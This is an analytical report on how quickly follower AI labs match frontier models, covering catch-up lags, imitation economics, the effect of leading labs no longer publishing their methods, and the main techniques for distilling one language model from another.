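OpenAI showed the scores of its next reasoning model, o3, in December 2024, four months before releasing it. xAI's Grok 4 matched o3 within months of the release, but no Chinese model did so in 2025. All these labs had seen the same demonstration, and the Chinese labs had just shown with R1 that they could train a reasoning model. But xAI used a great deal of compute, and the Chinese labs had much less. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so xAI seems to have made up for weaker methods with more compute.

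Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is the most recent case. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared three months later. It was well behind the strongest American models at attacking networks and, judging by Moonshot's trend, months away from matching Mythos Preview's general ability.

| Leader's result | What outsiders knew | Follower | Delay | How close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | full paper, paid access | DeepMind's Gopher | 7 months | better |
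| | | Meta's OPT-175B | 23 months | equal |
| AlphaFold 2 (late 2020) | scores, outline of the design | RoseTTAFold | 7 months | somewhat below |
| o1 (September 2024) | scores, use of RL, sample traces | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | slightly below |
| o3 (April 2025) | scores, paid access | xAI's Grok 4 | 3 months | equal |
| | | Chinese labs | over 8 months | below |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | test results | Kimi K3 | 3 months | well below |

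Famous reproductions also make imitation look faster than it is. People remember R1 because it came quickly, and nobody keeps a list of labs that tried to reproduce o1 and failed.

### Contests with visible and hidden leaders

None of these cases shows how fast the follower would have moved without the leader, because each happened only once. Programming contests come closer to showing this. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) describes 19 week-long contests that the software company MathWorks held between 1998 and 2012. Each had about 120 entrants and a problem too hard to solve exactly, so there was always room to improve. In the first six contests, everyone could see every entry's score and code from the start. From 2004 the organizers hid them for two days. On the first day entrants saw no scores,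 not even their own. On the second they saw only how their own entries ranked. From the third day everything was visible.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, used this change as a natural experiment. They compared the hidden phases with the same stretch of the fully open contests and with the later open phases of the same contests. Open phases had about 2.3 times as many record-setting entries as hidden ones over the same interval.

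Their explanation uses a simple model in which each attempt either starts afresh or changes one part of the best solution so far. If every attempt starts afresh, *n* attempts produce about ln *n* records, because each record is harder to beat than the last. If every attempt refines the best solution, they produce about *n* / ln *n*, because after each improvement the search moves to another part that can still be improved. Leaving constants aside, a thousand attempts produce about 7 records by starting afresh and 145 by refining. Only people who can see the best solution can refine it, so hiding it pushes everyone else towards starting afresh.

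Yin and Wang apply the idea to AI, expecting faster progress where labs release designs, code or weights, and expecting rivals to depend on rarer leaps where leaders withhold them. That is plausible, but the figure of 2.3 is weak evidence about feasibility demonstrations. In the open phases, entrants got working code that they could copy and resubmit at once, which is closer to downloading a model's weights than to reading an announcement. No phase let them see the best score without the code behind it. The closest was the second day, when an entrant in fortieth place knew that 39 entries were better.

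The figure also counts records regardless of their size. Miu and colleagues found that among entries that took the lead, small changes to the previous leading entry outnumbered new approaches by 16 to 1, but the average new approach improved the score about ten times as much as the average small change. Twice as many records may therefore mean much less than twice the progress. Attempts in the contests also cost almost nothing, whereas an AI lab that has read a rival's method still has to pay for the training run. Openness also reduced the variety of code in each contest as entrants copied the leader, and a field that copies one leader may be slower to find the next new approach.

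Yin and Wang's other test, which bears more directly on followers, used data science contests that kept solutions hidden. The current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts already made. The record holder could refine the best solution, but the others had to beat it without seeing it. Epoch's finding that every frontier model since 2023 has been American fits this pattern, although the American labs' advantage in compute could produce the same result without any secrecy.

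### What imitation costs in other industries

In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published data on the cost and time of imitating 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated how much an imitation would cost and how long it would take. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, defines imitation cost to include research, prototypes, plant and equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. Imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product goes on sale.

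On average, imitating a product cost 65 percent as much as inventing it and took 70 percent of the time. But Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that for about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as invention. For one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than invention, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products, which its patents did not reveal. Patents did little to stop imitators, who copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

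Information about rivals' research used to spread more slowly than it does today. Mansfield's survey of 100 American firms found that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and how a new product worked within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of citations, put the most common delay between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. DeepSeek released R1 less than a year after OpenAI released o1, before a typical firm in Mansfield's survey would have learned how a rival's new product worked.

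At Mansfield's average speed, an imitator needs 70 percent of the time the innovator took. If a leading AI lab takes nine months over each new model and a follower starts copying it on the day of release, the follower finishes a little over six months later and stays that far behind for as long as it only imitates. This is close to the observed lag, but the match is weak evidence because the nine-month figure is an assumption.

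Meta's reproduction of GPT-3 does not fit the averages. Cottier estimates that Meta spent $6 million on compute, including trial and error, which was 12 percent of the $49 million OpenAI had spent. Meta's project took 85 percent as long as OpenAI's. Most of the saving on the final run came from better chips, which Meta would have had without OpenAI's help. A follower in AI can save a lot by waiting for compute to get cheaper, which makes it hard to tell how much it saves by imitation.

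AI also combines two kinds of product that differed in Mansfield's data. A new drug was often cheap and quick to copy once a rival had worked out its composition, which is why patents mattered more for drugs than for anything else in the sample. Many AI methods are similarly easy to copy, since a rival can use them after reading a few sentences. But training a model also requires chips, and each imitator has to pay for its own, as it would for a chemical plant.

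Followers also still need a lot of compute to acquire know-how. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if the leaders' results had already answered their questions. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept advancing. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their weights. Epoch therefore doubts that reproducing the leaders' innovations could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

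## Did followers slow down when leading labs stopped publishing their methods?

Leading labs used to make their models easier to reproduce by publishing how they built them. OpenAI and Google stopped doing this for their best models in 2023, and followers did not fall further behind over the next three years. So the leaders' papers were probably not the main thing keeping followers close. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because followers gained other ways to learn from the leaders at about the same time and still had years of published work to draw on.

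### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In its May 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI came close to giving a recipe. It listed how many tokens (words or pieces of words) came from each source of training text and how heavily it weighted each source. It also explained how it cleaned the web pages that made up most of the text. It trained a simple classifier to tell books, Wikipedia and other edited writing from ordinary web text, kept the pages that looked more like the edited writing, and removed near-duplicates. But it identified two of its five sources only as "Books1" and "Books2".

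OpenAI's report on GPT-4, from March 2023, runs to about 100 pages and contains almost none of this.

| Item | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Transformer with 96 layers, reads 2,048 tokens at a time | "Transformer-style" |
| Size | 175 billion weights, plus seven smaller versions | nothing |
| Data sources | five, with the size and share of each | public and licensed data |
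| Data cleaning | method described | nothing |
| Amount of training text | 300 billion tokens | nothing |
| Compute | 3.14 × 10^23 operations | nothing |
| Chips | Nvidia V100s in a Microsoft cluster | nothing |
| Training settings | batch size, learning rate | nothing |
| Gains from scale | results for all eight sizes | a curve in units of GPT-4's own compute |
| Test results | dozens of benchmarks | dozens of exams and benchmarks |
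| Safety | tests for bias, discussion of misuse | a 60-page system card |

OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would matter more later. The main part of the training method that OpenAI did explain was a safety technique, in which GPT-4 judged whether the model in training had correctly refused a harmful request and OpenAI added that judgment to the reward.

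### The other labs

Google made the same change within weeks. In April 2022 it had published the size of PaLM (540 billion weights), the mix of training data and the number of chips. In May 2023 it withheld the size and design details of PaLM 2. The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff in February 2023 that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. A year later, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing. Many of them had left universities on the promise that they could keep publishing.

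Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules again in 2025. Seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times that the lab had added stricter vetting to protect its edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals and that some papers had to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management blocked other papers entirely, including those with sensitive information about Gemini or comparisons that made it look bad. Google researchers had introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in a 2017 paper. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out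 the Transformer paper for general use now."

That paper has become the standard example in warnings against openness. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"; 许, 2026) cites Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta, who notes that Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid Google for it. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas contrasts AI companies with drug companies, which can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent. An AI company gains little by disclosing an advance.

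Anthropic published little about its methods to begin with. It has not disclosed the size or data mix of any Claude model, and in March 2023 it said it generally keeps capabilities research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The argument for slowing only the leaders rests on the same belief, that what a leader publishes speeds up everyone else. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom 许 also quotes, thinks AI research can hasten dangerous models whether companies publish it or keep it secret.

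Meta has gone back and forth on openness. It listed the data sources of its first Llama model in February 2023, but five months later described those of Llama 2 only as publicly available. In July 2024 it published a long, detailed paper on Llama 3. Epoch AI noted that by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing its next models with closed weights, though it planned to offer open versions eventually.

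### Scores and counts

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives companies one point for each fact they disclose from a list of 100. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

These averages are not comparable from year to year. In 2024 the team let companies submit reports containing facts they had never made public, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025 it rewrote the list of facts and added new companies, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The changes at individual companies are better evidence, although the new list affects them too. Between 2024 and 2025 Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, while OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI ranked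 first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. xAI scored 14 in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing particular facts; AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

However, the index is a poor guide to what a competitor could learn. In 2025, only three of its 100 points are for training methods and three for data processing. Nine are for compute, including the energy, carbon and water used in training, and many of the rest are for usage policies, customers and bug reports. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points, although DeepSeek's papers explain its training methods at length.

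Training code is closer to what followers want. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without any. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in 2025 developers released 80 of 95 notable models without training code and only four with fully open code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also stopped reporting the number of weights, dataset size and training time for several of their largest models.

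Counts of papers are harder to interpret. John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues searched for papers led by staff of 317 AI start-ups that had been worth more than $1 billion, Xu reports. More than half of the start-ups had never led one. All 317 together produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, eight had led five or more papers. Yet OpenAI received almost 40 percent of all citations in the dataset, so a few papers can matter a great deal. The study leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now describe most of their work. It also covers only start-ups, so it doesn't include Google or Meta.

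*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that big technology companies funded about 10 percent of papers at the top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Their share started to fall after 2020, two years before the leading labs stopped publishing their methods. The study suggests that companies were cutting costs and moving to preprints, which conference counts miss.

### What the leaders still published in 2026

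The five leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all issued fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, considers Anthropic the most open because it publishes the rules for how its models should behave and the standing instructions it gives them. It also criticizes some frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds and independent audits.

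Labs usually publish a system card, or model card, with each new model, describing tests of what the model can do, how people might misuse it and how well the safeguards hold. The cards are not always on time. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without one and that OpenAI's card for its Deep Research tool came weeks late. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose such evaluations but give outsiders too little detail to repeat them. Rivals can learn a lot from a system card about what is now possible but very little about how the lab achieved it.

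OpenAI went further in this direction with *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026. It covers how much OpenAI's staff use AI agents, how the cost compares with that of human labor, and how the number of experiments has changed. Followers can learn from it whether automating research is worth the cost, which they would otherwise have to pay to find out themselves.

California now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied, while xAI sued, citing trade secrets and free speech, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. The summaries can be very general, so they probably reveal little. Trade secrets also affect what independent testers may say. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over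 what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

### Did the lag grow?

If followers had depended mainly on the leaders' papers, their lag should have grown after 2022. The table lists the leaders' main steps towards secrecy alongside the lag of the best Chinese model, because that lag has the longest record available.

| Period | What leaders disclosed | Lag of the best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
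| 2020–2022 | full papers on GPT-3 and PaLM | about 26 months behind GPT-3 |
| 2023 | no size, data or compute for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 14 months behind GPT-4 |
| September 2024 | o1's use of RL, with most reasoning traces hidden | 4 months behind o1 |
| 2025 | DeepMind delays or blocks papers | more than 8 months behind o3 |
| 2026 | system cards and test results | 4 to 5 months for Kimi K3 |

The first figure is rough. Epoch AI's series begins with GPT-4, so it has no earlier period to compare with. The 26 months run from the GPT-3 paper to August 2022, when Tsinghua University released GLM-130B. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 on a wide range of English tests, and it was probably the first Chinese model to do so. By this estimate, Chinese developers took almost twice as long to match a model whose methods OpenAI had published as to match one whose methods it kept secret.

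The improvement came partly from greater effort. Few companies were trying hard to match GPT-3 in 2020, whereas dozens were trying to match GPT-4 after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The other changes together outweighed the loss of the papers, but the papers may still have been useful.

How much the lag should have grown depends on how much the papers helped followers. Suppose a follower was keeping pace with the leaders and got a quarter of its speed from reading their papers. If nothing replaced the papers, it would then move at three quarters of the leaders' speed and lose three months every year. Over the 40 months between the releases of GPT-4 and Kimi K3, it would have lost ten months, and no increase that large appears in the record. If the papers had supplied only a tenth of its speed, it would have lost four months, which would be hard to detect because estimates of a single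 model's lag already differ by that much.

Papers might instead have saved followers a fixed amount of time on each new method, say two months of working out what the leader had done. Secrecy would then have raised the lag by two months and kept it there. We have no data series on the lag from before 2023, so we can't detect a one-time increase of that size.

Yin and Wang found that the record holder pulls away in closed contests, and they expect the same wherever a leader hides its work. If so, the gap in ability between AI labs should have kept widening after 2023. It narrowed until early 2025 and then widened for the rest of that year, so the prediction was only partly right. Their model also assumes that outsiders cannot examine the best solution, but anyone can buy answers from most leading AI models.

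### Published methods last a long time

Followers could still use everything that had already been published. A lab trying to match GPT-4 in 2023 had the Transformer design, the scaling laws of 2020, and two papers from March 2022. DeepMind's paper showed how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text, and OpenAI's explained how to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The 14 months it took to match GPT-4 may therefore show how fast followers move when the leaders have already published most of the methods.

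The first major method that a leader developed after it stopped publishing its methods was the large-scale RL behind o1. DeepSeek quickly reproduced it, which is the best evidence that followers can reproduce a method without a paper. But this is a single case, and DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm.

The Chinese labs took a long time to match o3, which may mean that secrecy had begun to slow followers, several years after the leaders' last full papers. But xAI had access to the same publications as the Chinese labs and caught up quickly. It had more compute, and founders who had worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google.

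### What may have hidden a loss

Three other things helped followers while leading labs published less, and each would have shortened the lag. The most important is probably distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 in the same year that it stopped describing its methods, so followers gained very good answers to train on just as they lost the published methods. Researchers also moved between labs and took with them what their employers no longer published. Followers had more chips too, because the world's AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, by Stanford HAI's estimate.

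In Epoch AI's explanation, papers hardly matter. It guesses, with low confidence, that the compute gap between American and Chinese labs has stayed about the same, and that this has kept the gap in ability about the same. But if compute were the only factor, the lag would be much longer than it is, so followers must be getting better methods from somewhere.

Followers may be getting methods from each other. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at the five main AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. The number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Followers such as DeepSeek now publish detailed reports on their own models, and these reports fill much of the role that OpenAI's and Google's papers once did.

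The leaders also read the followers' reports, but followers get nothing comparable in return. This should have helped the leaders pull away, which makes the steady lag more surprising. Either the reports contain little that the leaders need, or something else has offset the advantage.

### What papers ever conveyed

The leaders' papers were most useful for designing the network and choosing its size. A paper can convey a design in a diagram and a few equations. DeepMind's 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model is the clearest example of a result that took many experiments to find but that any lab could use without repeating them. DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that, for a fixed amount of compute, the number of weights and the amount of text should grow together, with roughly 20 tokens for every weight. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. Chinchilla, with 70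 billion weights, beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion.

This is also the knowledge followers can most easily get elsewhere. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its design from the files. Chinchilla's rule is still public, and a lab with enough chips can repeat the experiment on small models.

Leading labs shared only part of their data recipes. GPT-3's paper gave the proportions of its data sources but not the texts, so the volunteers at EleutherAI spent months assembling a substitute, the Pile, from 22 sources. The leaders no longer publish even the proportions. Good recipes still appear, mostly from outside the leading labs. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, releases the data and code of its OLMo models. OLMo 3.1 Think has nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4 but comes close to it on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI credits this to pruning,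 deduplicating and carefully selecting the training data.

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper described its whole post-training method. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used RL to train the first to give answers that the second scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. Later assistants have built on versions of this method, but OpenAI has published nothing as complete about how it trained its own.

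The leading labs never described in detail their RL environments, the tasks and scoring programs that a model practices on. These environments became central to training after the labs had stopped publishing their methods, and OpenAI did not say which tasks it used to train o1 or how it scored them. Epoch AI expects that labs with little compute will still have to build this infrastructure and run the training themselves, even if they also train on a leader's outputs.

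Engineering know-how rarely appeared in the leaders' papers either. Most of what is public comes from Meta, which was a follower at the time. With OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, Meta released its engineers' logbook of crashes, restarts and changes of settings. Its Llama 3 paper reports 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly from hardware faults, in 54 days of training on as many as 16,384 chips. A lab gains this kind of knowledge by running large training jobs or by hiring people who have.

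By 2023, followers could find elsewhere or work out for themselves most of what the leaders stopped publishing, and the leaders had seldom published the harder parts. A steady lag after 2023 is therefore to be expected. It does not show that papers were unimportant in 2017 or 2020, when followers were learning the basic design from them.

### How to isolate the effect

The cleanest evidence would be a list of techniques that a leader used but kept secret and outsiders later rediscovered, with the dates of each discovery. Cryptography has such a list because governments eventually released their secrets. Clifford Cocks, at the British signals agency GCHQ, found the method now called RSA in 1973, and three academics published it in 1977. His colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for strangers to agree on a secret key in 1974, two years before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published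 it. IBM's code designers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that academics did not publish until about 1990.

These delays of 2, 4 and 16 years are probably much longer than any in AI. The academics did not know that someone had already succeeded, and they had no product to examine. An AI follower usually knows that a leader has succeeded and has a product to examine. Many more people are also searching in AI, and they share the same earlier literature.

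DeepMind's embargo could supply similar dates for AI. For every paper it held back for six months, the lab knows when its researchers finished the work and could check when outsiders first published the same idea. If outsiders often published first, the embargo did little to slow followers. Patent applications could also provide dates, since most patent offices publish them 18 months after filing. An application for a training method would show when one lab had it, and papers or open code would show when other labs had it.

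Comparing how fast followers catch up in different subjects would also help. The leaders still publish a good deal about safety and about how models work internally, but little about training. If followers caught up as fast in training as in the other two, the papers would not be making much difference. But followers put far more effort into capabilities than into safety, so slower progress in safety would not show whether the papers help.

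The leaders may soon create a sharper test of how much followers depend on them by withholding models as well as methods. Anthropic already did this in part with Mythos Preview. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026 many employees at the two labs feared their newest internal models were too dangerous to release at all. Followers could not train on the answers of a model that nobody outside the lab can use, and they might not know what it can do. If their lag then grew, after staying steady through three years without papers, the leaders' models would have helped them more than the leaders' papers.

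## How is a model trained on another model's outputs?

Developers have five main ways to train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Each method needs different outputs from the teacher, ranging from plain text to the exact probability it gives every possible next word. A paid interface to a leading model returns little besides text, so a follower can use only some of these methods with a leader's model. The follower can use all of them with its own models and with open-weight ones.

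### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to reproduce all of the probabilities of a larger network, the teacher, instead of only its best answer. They used image and speech recognition networks, but the method also works for language models. The probabilities of wrong answers show how the teacher generalizes. For example, a good image classifier is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

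Many of these probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit *z* by a temperature *T* before converting it:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a sentence describes something barking in a yard, and only three words can come next.

| Next word | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student's logit | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 3 |
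|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5 | 95.0% | 66.5% | 4 | 90.9% | 57.6% |
| wolf | 2 | 4.7% | 24.5% | 1 | 4.5% | 21.2% |
| car | −1 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 1 | 4.5% | 21.2% |

Training then minimizes a loss with two parts:

L = (1 − w) · T² · H(p, q) + w · H(y, q₁).

Here *p* and *q* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature *T*, *q₁* is the student's at temperature 1, and *y* puts all its weight on the correct word. H(p, q) = −Σ p_i ln q_i is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The weight *w* is small. The factor T² compensates for the way a higher temperature shrinks the corrections from the first part.

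In the example, H(p, q) is 0.886, and it would fall to 0.832 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training on the correct word alone would push "wolf" and "car" down equally, since both are wrong. Matching the teacher's probabilities pushes "car" down and "wolf" slightly up, so the student also learns that wolves are more like dogs than cars are.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 after ordinary training and 74 after training on the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected one setting, it misread only 14 of the 1,010 threes in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like.

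Distillation in the strict sense needs the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token at each step. Anyone with the model's weights can compute these, but paid interfaces don't return them all. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that gave the probability of each token the model wrote and of up to five alternatives. According to EvoLink, a company that resells access to models, GPT-6 Astra no longer accepts that option. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore prefers the term "synthetic data" for what labs do with leaders' models today.

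### Fine-tuning on written answers

The simplest method needs only the teacher's text outputs. A developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest, using the same next-token prediction as in pre-training. The training program makes the largest adjustments at the tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, describes this method as the dominant approach.

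Text carries much less information per request than probabilities do. In the example, a customer who repeatedly asked the teacher to finish the sentence would see "wolf" about once in 21 answers and "car" about once in 424. The student would need hundreds of these answers to learn what it could learn from one list of probabilities.

Labs make up for this by using many prompts. The researcher natolambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, puts typical datasets at around a million prompts. Finding good prompts is often the hardest part, especially when each one needs an RL environment.

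The method's main weakness is that the student sees only situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it has seen no examples of how to recover, and in a long answer the errors accumulate. *On-Policy Distillation*, by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company that rents out training tools, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner rarely reaches. It also cites a 2023 study in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not its accuracy.

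### Reasoning traces and records of tool use

The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, so a reasoning trace gives the student far more text to learn from. Usually, the teacher solves problems with known answers, the developer keeps the traces that end correctly, and the student learns to write both the trace and the answer. For an agent, the equivalent of a trace is a record of the commands it issued and the results it got back. The customer's own software usually runs those commands, so the company selling the model can hide the reasoning between them but not the commands themselves.

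*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much traces add. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on material from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
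| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On GSM8K, nearly all the gain came from the traces. Training on final answers would also have taught the student what form an answer should take, so the jump to over 50 percent must come mostly from learning to write out the steps. Each step in a grade-school problem is easy, and the student could probably already do it. On MATH, the traces added at most five points over training on answers alone, probably because many single steps were too hard for a model of that size. Training on traces therefore teaches a student how to work through a problem, which helps most when it can already do the individual steps. A follower's best model is far larger than Llama-3.2-3B and should be able to use harder traces.

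### The teacher as a grader

In reinforcement learning, a program can score an attempt at a coding task by running tests, but there is no such simple check for an essay or a piece of advice. For these, a developer can send the student model's attempt to a stronger model with a written checklist, called a rubric, and use the score it returns as the reward. The developer needs only ordinary paid access to the stronger model, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude this way.

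A reinforcement learning (RL) run involves a great many attempts, and grading each one with a leader's model takes a paid request. natolambert argues that Chinese labs could not afford to use a model like Claude Fable as a grader throughout RL, and that it would not help much because such grading is messy. A small set of scores from a leader's model is more likely to help a lab start building its own grader.

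The score is also a single number for a whole attempt, so the student can learn that its answer was wrong but not where it went wrong. The student must also write all the attempts itself. Interconnects points out that this writing takes most of the compute in RL, and that another model's text cannot replace it.

### Correcting the student's own text

On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token of the student's own attempts. The student writes an answer. The teacher then processes that answer and computes, for each token, the probability it would have given that token at that point. The penalty for a token is

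ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability).

In the example at temperature 1, a student that writes "car" gets a penalty of ln(4.53% / 0.236%), or about 3. If it writes "dog" or "wolf", the penalty is close to zero. Training reduces the average penalty over what the student writes. This average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the chess comparison, this method is like a coach grading each of the beginner's own moves.

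On-policy distillation takes little compute, partly because the teacher only evaluates text that the small student generates. Alibaba's Qwen team started from a small model that scored 55 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of running time on one chip), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment in a simpler form and raised a similar model from 60 to 70 percent. It estimates that reaching the same score by training on more of a teacher's written answers would have taken 9 times as much compute, or 30 times if the developer also had to generate the answers.

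Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu all use on-policy distillation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learns from more than ten specialized teacher models. But the method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher did not write, and even OpenAI's old option to return probabilities covered only the model's own output. So a follower can use on-policy distillation with its own models or open-weight models, but not with the leaders' best models.

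Researchers have looked for ways around this that use text alone. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student for answers that network could not distinguish from the teacher's. Their student, a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, performed comparably to GPT-5-Chat on a set of chat prompts. However, another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, did the scoring, and a student trained to sound like GPT-5-Chat should do well on such a test whether or not it can solve hard problems. In *EvoOPD* (November 2026), the closed teacher writes comments on the student's attempt, and a model the developer controls uses them to compute a correction for each token. The most useful kind of comment changes as the student improves, so the developer has to keep querying the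 teacher.

| Method | What the teacher supplies | Does a paid interface allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | probabilities for the whole vocabulary | no, needs the weights |
| Written answers | text | yes |
| Traces and tool records | reasoning and actions | actions yes, reasoning mostly as summaries |
| Grading | a score for each attempt | yes, but each attempt costs money |
| On-policy distillation | probabilities for the student's text | no, though text-only substitutes exist |

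### The capacity gap

A small student model may learn less from a very strong teacher than from a weaker one, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. Hinton and colleagues saw something like it in 2015. When they shrank their student network to 30 units per layer, it learned best at moderate temperatures, which suggests that a student much too small for the task does better with only part of the information in the teacher's outputs.

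Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, checked whether this matters in practice. They repeated an earlier study of students with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and added each student's score before distillation, which the earlier study had left out. On five mathematics tests, distillation usually made the student worse. The new material may have overwritten some of the students' considerable earlier training in mathematics, but the cause is unclear. The earlier study had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This removed the stronger teacher's main advantage, which is supplying correct solutions to problems the weaker one fails.

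Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers scored more than 30 points higher than the students, and kept every correct solution. They compared a teacher with 14 billion weights to one with 72 billion. Distillation helped on 11 of the 15 tasks, and on 8 of those the smallest students showed signs of a capacity gap. But where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. The stronger teacher's advantage came mostly from supplying more correct examples, and there was little sign that its reasoning was better to learn from. Most results are single runs on small test sets, so the count of 8 is rough.

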